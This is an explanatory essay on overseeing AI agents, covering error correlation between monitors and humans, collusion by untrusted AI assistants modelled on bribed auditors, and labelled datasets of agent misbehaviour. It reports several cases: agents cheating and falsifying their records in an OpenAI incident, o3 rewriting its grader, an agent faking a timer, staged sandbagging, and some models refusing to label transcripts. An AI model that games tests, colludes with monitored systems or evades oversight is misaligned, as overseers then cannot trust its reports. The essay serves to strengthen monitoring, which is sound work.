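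A fairly weak human reviewer can be worth adding to an AI checker if the person's errors are less correlated with the checker's than a second AI's would be. Suppose that an AI checker misses 10 percent of cheating. If a second AI checker also misses 10 percent, and its misses have a correlation of 0.7 with the first's, both will miss 7.3 percent. If a person misses 30 percent, with a correlation of 0.3, the person and the first checker will both miss 7.1 percent. The person misses three times as much as the second AI checker but helps slightly more, because a larger share of the person's misses are cases that the first checker catches. These correlations are similar to those for synthetic images, but nobody has shown that they hold for agents' transcripts.

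But people share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That is about twice as good as the AI panel, but roughly half of the labels still added nothing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an average of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some cases mislead nearly everyone, and people with the same training can share a false theory, as the physicists who believed in the ether did.

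People also share errors with models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors were positively correlated. The researchers tried telling the models to correct for human mistakes, argue against the obvious view or rely on different information. This turned the positive correlation into a negative one in only one of 12 tests. Telling an assistant to think differently therefore does not reliably make its errors different.

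Even when people's errors differ from the AI's, overseers need to know whom to believe. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the majority view of three unaided people was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the items, with a relatively large share of these cases in the deception tasks. On another 15.5 percent, Sonnet was right and the majority wrong. Always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 percent to 78.0 percent. The researchers tried many automatic rules for choosing, mostly based on how confident the people and the model were. On average, even the best rules did slightly worse than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate. Confidence scores can't settle a disagreement between a person and an AI, so such a disagreement is a reason to investigate further, for example by running the program or asking an expert.

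Assistance can also make people's errors more like the AI's, which makes people less useful as a check on it. Raters without help were right on 36.7 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Among raters who saw three suggested answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6 percent. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so an organisation that looked only at average accuracy would have missed the loss. Raters given a different kind of help from Gemini showed a similar fall on the items that Gemini got wrong. In one of the tasks, unaided raters recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans, and those with help recognised 81.2 or 84.9 percent. The study did not establish that the assistance caused these differences, but they match the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found.

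The person's opinion can also influence the assistant's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors and an AI model each listed possible diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48 percent of the time when the model answered second, but 3 percent when it answered first. Some of the doctors' diagnoses were presumably correct, so repeating them was not always a mistake, but a model that has seen the doctor's list is no longer giving a separate opinion. The precaution of judging a case before seeing the other's view therefore applies to both the assistant and the person.

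## Assistants that may have a reason to mislead

An honest assistant that shares an error with the system under review would still report the problem if it noticed it. A colluding assistant notices the problem and hides it or makes it sound less serious. It can do this without any agreement with the system under review, as long as it has some aim that a truthful report would set back.

An overseer usually can't tell from one report whether an assistant made an honest mistake or meant to mislead. If an assistant reads o4-mini's transcript and calls the silenced assertion legitimate, it may have misunderstood the code, or it may have understood the code and misreported it.

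### Trusted and untrusted models

A trusted model is one that the overseer has specific grounds to believe will not deliberately mislead. It is usually a weaker model, because one reason to trust a model is that it could not keep up a deception without making mistakes that people would notice. If the overseer lacks such grounds, the model is untrusted, although it may be honest. Developers can use either kind to monitor other AI systems. A weaker monitor may not understand what it reads, but a stronger one is harder to trust because it may share the aims of the system under review.

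Suppose that 20 transcripts in a collection contain cheating, and that a trusted model has a 30 percent chance of recognising each one. Suppose also that an untrusted model has a 90 percent chance of recognising each one, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is colluding and reports nothing.

On average, the trusted model finds 6 of the 20 cheating agents and the untrusted model finds about 16. But the untrusted model has at least a 10 percent chance of finding none. For the trusted model, that chance is less than 0.1 percent (0.7 to the 20th power) if its misses are independent. The untrusted model is therefore better for estimating how much cheating there was, and the trusted model is better for detecting whether there was any. The trusted model loses this advantage if all 20 agents used the same trick and it doesn't understand that trick.

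Nobody knows the chance that a given model is colluding. Economists have studied a similar problem with human auditors, whose honesty is also uncertain.

### Auditors who take bribes

In the economic models, an owner hires a manager, who knows something the owner does not, and an auditor, who can find it out. The manager may bribe the auditor to keep quiet. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) credits the economist Jean Tirole with the first study of such bribes, in 1986. Earlier work mostly assumed that auditors act in the owner's interest.

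*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) describes a simple version of this problem. A capable manager can pass as a less capable one and collect more pay than the work requires, an excess economists call a rent. The auditor sometimes finds proof of the manager's real ability, and can hide that proof but not forge it. The manager can offer a bribe to keep the proof hidden, but bribes are hard to arrange in secret, so the auditor receives only part of their value. To get the proof, the owner has to pay the auditor at least as much as the bribe would be worth to the auditor.

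Suppose the rent is 10 and the auditor finds proof 80 percent of the time. Without an auditor, the owner loses 10. If half of any bribe is lost, the owner has to pay the auditor 5 for proof, and the expected loss falls to 6 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5). If none of the bribe is lost, the owner has to pay the full 10 for proof and gains nothing from the audit. The auditor is therefore useful only to the extent that bribery is difficult. An assistant that already shares the aims of the system under review would be a very bad case because it would need no bribe.

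*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company whose shareholders can choose between a free internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. The best contract may include external audits at random, so the shareholders don't pay for one every time.

An untrusted assistant resembles the internal auditor because it can easily read everything but may not report honestly. Careful review without AI assistance resembles an external auditor. But in the same auditing model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. This counts against relying on a trusted AI model that understands little of what it reads, or on human reviewers who cannot judge the work, even if they are honest.

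### How often an honest auditor has to look

Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and loses 100 if caught. If an honest auditor checks 10 percent of cases and recognises all the cheating in them, the expected loss from cheating is also 10 (0.1 × 100), so the agent gains nothing on average by cheating. An auditor who recognises only half of the cheating has to check 20 percent of cases to have the same effect. One who recognises less than a tenth of it cannot deter the agent even by checking every case.

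A higher penalty lets an honest auditor check fewer cases. If the penalty is 1,000, checking 1 percent of cases is enough. But if the auditor takes bribes, a higher penalty can backfire. An agent who is caught would pay the auditor up to the full penalty to stay silent, so when the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000, the owner has to offer the auditor more to refuse the bribe. This is why Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even if punishments have no upper limit and audits are free.

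The owner may also not know whether the auditor is honest, just as an overseer may not know whether an untrusted model is. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) describes two options. The owner can pay auditors to refuse bribes, which means also paying the honest ones who would have refused anyway, or tolerate some collusion and accept weaker deterrence. In the example with a penalty of 100, if half of all auditors are honest and the rest keep quiet for a trivial sum, the owner now has to audit 20 percent of cases. If fewer than one auditor in ten is honest, even auditing every case is not enough.

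Uncertainty about whether assistants are honest is a worse problem with AI than with people. Among many human auditors, some will probably be honest. But if an overseer uses 100 copies of one model, and that model has a 50 percent chance of being honest, there is probably a 50 percent chance that none of the copies is honest.

Other economic models give more reasons not to rely on the 10 percent figure. In *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004), more frequent audits help only if the auditor can forge evidence, and make no difference if the auditor is honest or if a colluding auditor can only conceal evidence. The distinction between concealing and forging also matters for AI assistants, because a program can check an assistant's quotations against the transcript but cannot show that the assistant quoted everything important.

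An auditor can also collude by agreeing in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from misreporting what an audit found. An overseer who reads "nothing found" can't easily tell whether the AI assistant hid something or barely searched.

Khalil and Lawarree (2006) consider an owner who cannot commit to auditing in advance. If the auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud do not help. They use this result to explain the demand for independent external auditors.

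### Two auditors who can expose each other

In their prisoner's dilemma paper, Kofman and Lawarree show that an owner who has no honest auditor may still get the truth from two who would both take bribes. The owner sends both to examine the same manager, and neither knows what the other will report. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth has evidence to prove it, so the owner rewards that auditor and punishes the other.

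Suppose the manager's rent is 10. The manager needs both auditors to lie, so he can offer each at most 5. The owner sets both the reward for exposing a lie and the penalty for the liar at 6. The table gives the result for one auditor, depending on what the other does.

| This auditor | If the other tells the truth | If the other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 6 |
| Lies | −1 | 5 |

Telling the truth is better in both columns, so both auditors do it and the owner never has to pay the reward. The arrangement works whenever the reward is larger than the bribe and the penalty is at least as large.

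The scheme also requires that the auditors cannot communicate, and collusion becomes more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly. Two auditors also cost twice as much as one. The owner can save money by raising the penalty and sending the second auditor only some of the time, but Kofman and Lawarree find that this works only if the owner sometimes, but not always, tells the second auditor which of them came first, without letting the manager know when. The manager may then face an auditor who demands more than the manager would gain by paying a second bribe.

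### Whether penalties would deter a model

All of these results assume that people weigh their possible gains against their possible losses. An owner can estimate how much a bribe or a job is worth to an auditor. Estimating how much an AI with a hidden aim would lose by reporting truthfully is much harder, so an overseer has no obvious numbers to replace the 10 and the 100.

It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a model that lies. The fear of losing a salary may deter an employee from lying. A model has no salary, but its developer can retrain it or stop using it. Retraining can make a model lie less by changing the model itself, whether or not the model feared the change. A model that reasons about its future might try to avoid retraining, much as an employee tries to avoid dismissal, but to deter it, an overseer would have to know how strongly it wanted to avoid retraining.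 The developer could also penalise only those lies that someone detects.

The agents in the OpenAI incident had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them, but they held back from submitting those answers because they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to METR, OpenAI had apparently never put that check in place, and the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

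But they worked on ways to make the cheating look legitimate, including changing their own records, rather than giving it up. In the deterrence example, an agent can only cheat or not cheat, whereas these agents looked for a third option. They were also the agents under review, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how an assistant that reviews others would react to an expected check.

### Copies of one model

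The arrangement with two auditors also assumes that each would accept a reward at the other's expense, which two copies of one model might not do. With the numbers in the table, the two auditors receive a total of 10 if both lie, 5 (6 − 1) if one exposes the other, and nothing if both tell the truth. Copies that cared only about their joint result would therefore both lie. A larger reward would not change this in this setup. The reward has to be smaller than the rent of 10, and the penalty is at least as large as the liar's bribe, so a pair in which one exposes the other always receives less than 10 in total.

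Stopping the copies from communicating may not make their choices independent either, because two copies that receive almost the same input will often make the same choice. If each copy expects this, it compares the result if both tell the truth (0 each) with the result if both lie (5 each), instead of treating the other's choice as fixed.

We don't know how far real copies behave like this. METR reports that some agents at OpenAI risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments meant to produce information for the group. That looks like a common aim, but some of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, and a general method of cheating would have helped most of them individually. The investigators also found some conflicts between agents.

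The agents ran on more than one model, so using a different model does not guarantee a separate party. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". An overseer who has one copy check another should therefore not treat the checker as independent without some evidence that it would expose the other copy.

### What the investigators could not rule out

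METR's investigators faced this problem when they had Sol read transcripts for them, some of which came from copies of Sol. They noticed no deliberate deception by Sol but acknowledge that they could not rule it out, and they would not have noticed deception that succeeded.

Their results provide somewhat better evidence. Sol helped them establish how many agents had joined the attack and that some had falsified their records. An assistant determined to protect the agents would presumably have hidden more of this. Several of Sol's mistakes, such as reporting differences that did not exist, did not obviously benefit anyone and look like ordinary unreliability. Sol's leniency towards the agents is harder to interpret, because an honest habit and a mild preference for the agents would look the same.

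A colluding assistant could still report only what the investigators were likely to discover anyway. Sol had no clear reason to invent the finding that no agent tried to warn a human about the attack, because that finding does not favour the agents. A finding that cleared the agents of something worse would deserve more suspicion.

### Tools from the company under review

Even an assistant with no aims of its own can favour the company that supplies it. The supplier decides how to train the model and which version to offer, so it could make the model less thorough on certain subjects. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Sol, but the company was under review while also supplying the review's main tool.

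OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation could cover, and it allowed the public report to include only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. It commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR also says that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

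AI companies have long given METR free computing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described receiving non-public access and computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. If METR itself had paid the $400,000 for Sol, it would have avoided the gift but still depended on OpenAI's model.

Proposals to change the funding have the same limitation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. This would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it is assessing, though still dependent on the industry as a whole, but it would not give the evaluator an assistant from another source.

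An evaluator who refused everything a company offers would lose a great deal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work inside AI companies may achieve little without access or resources. Only the company has the records evaluators need, but evaluators have more choice about which model reads those records, at least if the company lets the records leave its systems or lets another developer's model in.

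### What the AEF-1 standard covers

AEF-1 is the best-known attempt to define independence for outside evaluators of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025 as a standard with a checklist. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 requires that the company under review has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. The checklist covers the current jobs of the evaluation's staff as well.

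None of the provisions Bak-Coleman quotes mentions the AI tools an evaluator uses. Free access to a model from the company under review is neither a job nor a shareholding, and would not normally amount to control. The general duty to disclose conflicts might cover it, and METR did disclose its credits.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to give evaluators the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do similar work. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Free credits would meet that last condition if the company gave them regardless of the findings. The letter's demand for equal access is reasonable, since an evaluator with worse tools than the company's staff will find less. But if those tools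 include the company's models, an evaluator who uses them to judge the evidence becomes more dependent on the company.

Much of the criticism of the Forum concerns people and money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its members have close ties to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard, and Bak-Coleman then wrote the second article, on gaps in that standard.

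AEF-1 has a gap on recent work as well as on pending job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor of the company being evaluated from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

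These examples show weaknesses in the rules, but they do not show that any evaluation reached a wrong conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum presents AEF-1 as one example of the terms that evaluators need and says that much more work is needed. Evaluators can also go beyond the standard, as SecureBio says its own principles do.

A similar checklist for assistants could cover who made the model, who paid for its use, whether the supplier could change it during the evaluation, and which findings the evaluator confirmed without the model. METR's report already provides some of this information for Sol.

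## Unaided human labels and what they make measurable

Evaluators who check some of a model's findings without using the model can count how often it was wrong. This is the best argument for keeping AI out of at least one part of oversight, because an overseer can learn how accurate an assistant is only by comparing its findings with judgements that the assistant did not influence.

Suppose 100 transcripts contain cheating and the assistant flags 80 of them. A careful labeller who hasn't seen the assistant's verdicts finds all 100, and the overseer correctly concludes that the assistant catches 80 percent. A labeller who sees the verdicts first may accept some of the wrong ones. If she accepts half of the assistant's 20 misses, she records only 90 cases, and the assistant seems to catch 89 percent (80 ÷ 90). If she accepts all 20, it seems to catch everything. Over-reliance on the assistant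 therefore lets its mistakes through and also hides them from anyone who uses the labels to count them.

Unaided people also make mistakes, as the online fact-checkers did, so a reference label can be wrong. But someone who has not seen the assistant's verdicts cannot copy its mistakes.

Researchers who test search engines have argued since 2023 about whether AI labels can replace human labels, and they have tried both on the same data.

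### An answer key for search engines

To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents it should find. The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, has produced these answer keys since 1991 with support from NIST, the US government's standards institute. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the process. Several teams run their search engines on the same questions, and TREC pools the top results. The person who wrote each question then reads the pooled documents and decides which are relevant. The judging typically takes six contractors two to four weeks.

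A language model can judge the relevance of documents in much less time than people can. *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes a range of arrangements. At one end, people judge every document without AI. In between, they might read AI-written summaries, or accept or reject an AI's judgements. At the other end, the AI judges alone. The article concludes that researchers do not yet understand enough to leave people out.

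Soboroff, who works at NIST but gives a personal view, rejects AI-written answer keys outright because no search engine can score higher than the answer key. If a language model writes the key, an engine that is better than the model loses points wherever it is right and the model is wrong.

In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues tried an extreme version of automatic judging, in which they picked documents from the pool at random and called them relevant. The best search engines then looked as bad as the worst. Other researchers later explained that this method gave higher scores to engines that returned the same documents as the others, but the best engines were the best because they found documents that the others missed.

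Human answer keys also limit the performance they can measure. Soboroff acknowledges that assessors make mistakes, that another person would judge some documents differently, and that a search engine better than the assessor would lose points where the two disagreed. But search engines exist to help people, so human judgement is at least the right target.

That reason applies only partly to the oversight of AI agents. People decide what counts as cheating, just as they decide what they find relevant. But whether o4-mini's edit left the duplicates in place is a question of fact. A labeller can get it wrong, so a human label is good evidence but not conclusive.

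Soboroff also allows an exception when the model writing the answer key has information that the systems under test lack, for example from training on human judgements of the same questions. An assistant that can see the official fix for a bug has a similar advantage over the agent that had to find one.

### Replacing the assessors

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, although Soboroff was a co-author. They used that year's TREC, for which 19 teams submitted 77 sets of search results, called runs. An AI tool called UMBRELA, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded passages for all 301 questions on a scale from 0 (nothing to do with the question) to 3 (devoted to answering it). NIST's assessors graded passages for some of the questions in one of three ways:

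- For 27 questions, they judged all the pooled passages without AI.
- For 29 questions, UMBRELA first removed the passages it had graded 0. The assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades.
- For 30 questions, UMBRELA removed the same kind of passage, and the assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them.

Removing passages cut the assessors' reading by about 40 percent.

The researchers then ranked the runs by each set of labels and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of runs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When the researchers scored the runs with a common measure of the top 20 results, UMBRELA's ranking and the unaided assessors' ranking had a tau of 0.89, which means they disagreed about the order of about one pair in 18.

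Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking search engines. The two methods that combined assessors with UMBRELA came no closer to the unaided assessors' ranking than UMBRELA did alone, so paying people to work with the AI had no obvious benefit.

On single questions, UMBRELA and the unaided assessors agreed much less, with an average tau of 0.55. Averaging a run's scores over 27 questions partly cancels out UMBRELA's errors on individual questions. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), AI labels also produced similar rankings on Portuguese-language collections by three measures of search quality, but not by two others.

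The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. Of the passages UMBRELA gave the top grade, they gave 263 the same grade and another 384 the second-highest. One question asked what the Roman general Marius had changed. A passage that described him in a series of clues, without naming him, got the top grade from UMBRELA and a 0 from the assessor. In another case, the researchers thought UMBRELA was right and the assessor was wrong. No two assessors judged the same question, so the study cannot show whether UMBRELA disagreed with people more than they would have disagreed with each other.

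Seeing the grades may also have influenced the assessors. On single questions, the average tau between their labels and UMBRELA's was 0.72 when they saw UMBRELA's grades and 0.62 when they judged a filtered set without seeing the grades. The two groups of questions were different and small, so the gap may be due to chance, but it fits with people drifting towards a grade they have already seen.

### Circular evaluation

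Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, first question what the tau of 0.89 means, because some runs were so poor that any method would have ranked them low, which makes the two rankings look more alike. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51, and the two methods ranked 24 percent of the pairs in opposite orders. Anyone claiming to have built a better search engine has to show it among those top runs. Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 questions.

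Their main objection is to circular evaluation, which *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes as a leak of the evaluation signal into the system under test. This happens easily in search, because an engine and an AI judge both estimate how relevant a document is. A developer can build the judge into the engine so that the documents the judge prefers rank highest.

Clarke's team did this on purpose for TREC 2024. They collected the results of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge them, and submitted the documents ranked by its judgments. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human assessors'.

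This can happen even when developers are honest. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results. By the human labels, the reordering consistently improved the runs, so honest developers would have good reason to do it. But UMBRELA's labels then no longer separated good runs from mediocre ones. Among the top 60, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' labels ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite order. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones.

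The simulation is an extreme case, because the runs used exactly the labels they were later scored against. Less of the signal would leak if a developer used another model or other instructions. But changing the model may not be enough, since *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that AI judges rated their own ranking system highest and related systems next.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dietz and colleagues accept that AI judges can rank systems that do not themselves use AI judges. They note that most runs in 2024 did not, but expect more runs to use them in future.

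The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose a developer trains an agent until an AI monitor rarely flags it, then cites the low number of flags as evidence of good behavior. The agent may have stopped cheating or learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and the number of flags cannot distinguish the two. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their judge was accepting more and more wrong solutions only because they had kept the correct answers out of the training. With agents, the closest substitute is a set of human labels that the developer has not used for training.

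### Keeping AI away from the labellers

An organisation that pays for human labels may receive labels made by AI. *Who Determines What Is Relevant?* cites research indicating that a large proportion of crowdworkers already use language models to work faster. If a labeller pastes transcripts into a chatbot, the overseer compares one AI with another but reports the result as human agreement. To prevent this, the organisation has to forbid labellers from using AI and enforce the ban, for example by having them work on computers that cannot reach a chatbot.

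AI can also influence labels before anyone starts judging, by shaping the criteria. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors graded each passage by how many parts of a long question it answered. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had drafted the list of parts, which people then reviewed and edited where necessary. The filtering in 2024 caused a different problem. Nobody read the passages that UMBRELA removed, so the 2024 labels can't be used to check whether any of them were relevant.

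The most relevant example for overseers is *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built AI "scanners" to find flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer that the agent could look up. Five people labelled the transcripts. During the scanners' development, the labellers could ask other AI models for help but did not see the scanners' output. For the final test, they saw that output too.

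The final labels may therefore be closer to the scanners' verdicts than unaided labels would have been. But the labellers clearly didn't accept every verdict, since by their labels the scanner that used GPT-5.4 caught 70 percent of the transcripts in which the agent had access to the answer and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others.

Mohl and colleagues also point to a drawback of refusing help, which is that their labellers would have found some of the flaws difficult or impossible to identify without AI. If unaided labels were the only standard, an assistant's correct report of such a flaw would count as a false alarm. To avoid this, people could label every case unaided first, then use whatever tools help to investigate where they and the assistant disagree. The overseer should keep the original labels as well as the corrected ones, because investigating only the disagreements will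 never reveal a flaw that both the person and the assistant missed.

Labelling without help is also hard work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that two people read the same criteria differently, that people change their criteria as they see more cases, and that many lose interest because the task is tedious. It suggests having people decide which information matters and AI search for it in large amounts of text. For o4-mini's task, a programmer could specify that a proper repair removes the duplicates, and an assistant could check thousands of attempts for that. This makes good use of the programmer's knowledge, but someone still has to read some of the attempts unaided to find out how many the assistant got wrong.

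When people do review an AI's labels, Dietz and colleagues suggest adding some deliberately wrong ones to identify reviewers who approve labels without really checking them.

### Labelled transcripts of AI agents

METR had been using language models to look for misbehaviour in its own tests, but had no set of known cases to check the models against. METR (2025) therefore released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, and METR's staff and contractors read 2,690 of them.

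MALT covers two main kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a task in a way its designers didn't intend, as o4-mini did when it silenced the assertion. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous capability.

MALT contains 103 transcripts of reward hacking in which agents tried to get around the rules of a task without being told to. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and some AI classification, and a person then reviewed each one.

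Almost all of the sandbagging is staged. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to sabotage tasks, refuse them or otherwise underperform without getting caught. Its reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so METR had another Claude model edit the mentions out. This produced 1,505 transcripts. METR also looked for natural cases and found none of the serious kinds. It found 32 transcripts in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left, though these may have an innocent explanation.

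People confirmed that another 1,014 transcripts were innocent. The remaining 8,229 are probably innocent, but nobody has read them thoroughly, and METR estimates that about 6 percent have the wrong label.

METR used the transcripts that people had read to test several AI monitors. It judged that its staff could cope with monitors wrongly flagging about 5 percent of innocent transcripts. At that false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging. In one surprising miss, an agent had to make a program faster and instead changed the clock so that the program seemed to run a thousand times faster. A monitor using o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

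In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in a pilot study. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, as METR had, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5 percent false-positive rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. All the models that reviewed it recognised this as reward hacking.

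Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Claude Sonnet 5 also refused so often that Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) replaced it as a judge in *Audit tools of the trade*. Refusals are easier to overlook when a model refuses only some transcripts. Those may be the most alarming ones, so an overseer who ignores the refusals could underestimate how much misbehaviour there was.

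The figure for reward hacking rests on about a hundred cases, all found by METR's search methods. If some reward hacking leaves no unusual score or telling keyword, it is probably missing from MALT, and the true detection rate is lower. The figure for sandbagging measures how well models recognise staged sandbagging, which METR says is often obvious. Real sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model, and METR doubts that anyone could always recognise it from a single transcript.

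A great advantage of staged cases is that nobody has to judge them. METR, for example, knows which agents it told to underperform. According to Dietz and colleagues, the design company Canva tests its search engine in a similar way. An AI invents a document and a query from someone trying to find it again, so Canva knows the right result from the start. Canva then confirms improvements in tests with real people. The argument for refusing AI assistance is therefore really an argument for labels that the assistant did not influence, and human judgement is only one source of them. But a person still has to decide whether the staged cases are enough like the real ones.

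### Estimating a rate and catching every case

Suppose an overseer has 100,000 transcripts, 1 percent of which contain misbehaviour, and an assistant that catches 98 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The best models had roughly these detection and false-positive rates on reward hacking in the pilot.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
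| Innocent | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

The assistant flags 5,930 transcripts, and about five out of six are innocent. People have to read all 5,930 to find the 980 bad ones. Another 20 bad transcripts are among the 94,070 that the assistant cleared, or about one in every 4,700.

An overseer who only wants to know how common misbehaviour is doesn't have to read all the flagged transcripts. The share that the assistant flags consists of the bad transcripts it catches and the innocent ones it flags by mistake:

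flagged share = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (5.93 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5), or 1 percent. The overseer gets the right answer from the assistant's flags even though most of them are wrong and the overseer doesn't know which.

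But the overseer has to know the assistant's error rates, and small mistakes in them matter a lot when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the overseer believes the false-positive rate is 5 percent, but it is 5.5 percent. The assistant then flags 6,425 transcripts, and the overseer estimates that about 1.5 percent of transcripts are bad, when the true share is about 1 percent. If 20 percent of transcripts were bad, the same mistake would hardly matter, because the estimate would be 20.4 percent.

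These error rates have to be measured against reference labels, and many are needed. With 1,014 innocent transcripts, the number that people confirmed for MALT, an overseer can measure a false-positive rate of 5 percent to within about 1.3 percentage points. An error of that size could make a true rate of 1 percent appear as anything from 0 to 2.4 percent. Measuring the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 innocent transcripts.

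Adding more AI labels doesn't help much if the AI raises many false alarms. *The RAT* (2026) tested this on systems that look up documents to answer questions. It added 5,000 labels from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with a high false-positive rate, to 200 human labels. The uncertainty range around one estimate shrank only from 0.094 to 0.080, and the average error stayed about the same.

It often takes less work to label some of the flagged transcripts. If people read 300 of the 5,930, chosen at random, they will find about 50 bad ones. The overseer can then estimate that the flagged transcripts include between 730 and 1,230 bad ones, without knowing the false-positive rate. The estimate leaves out whatever the assistant missed, so people also have to read some of the cleared transcripts. Mohl and colleagues sampled both groups and weighted the results by group size.

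Rereading a sample of the transcripts an assistant has cleared can show that it misses many bad ones, but not that it misses none. Suppose an assistant has cleared 1,000 transcripts, 50 of them bad, and a person rereads 60 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad transcript is slightly more than 95 percent (1 − 0.95 to the 60th power). If only one of the 1,000 is bad, the chance of finding it is 6 percent (60 ÷ 1,000), and the person would have to reread 950 transcripts to raise it to 95 percent. These figures assume that the person always recognises misbehaviour. Someone who recognises it 80 percent of the time has a less than 5 percent chance of finding the single bad transcript by rereading 60.

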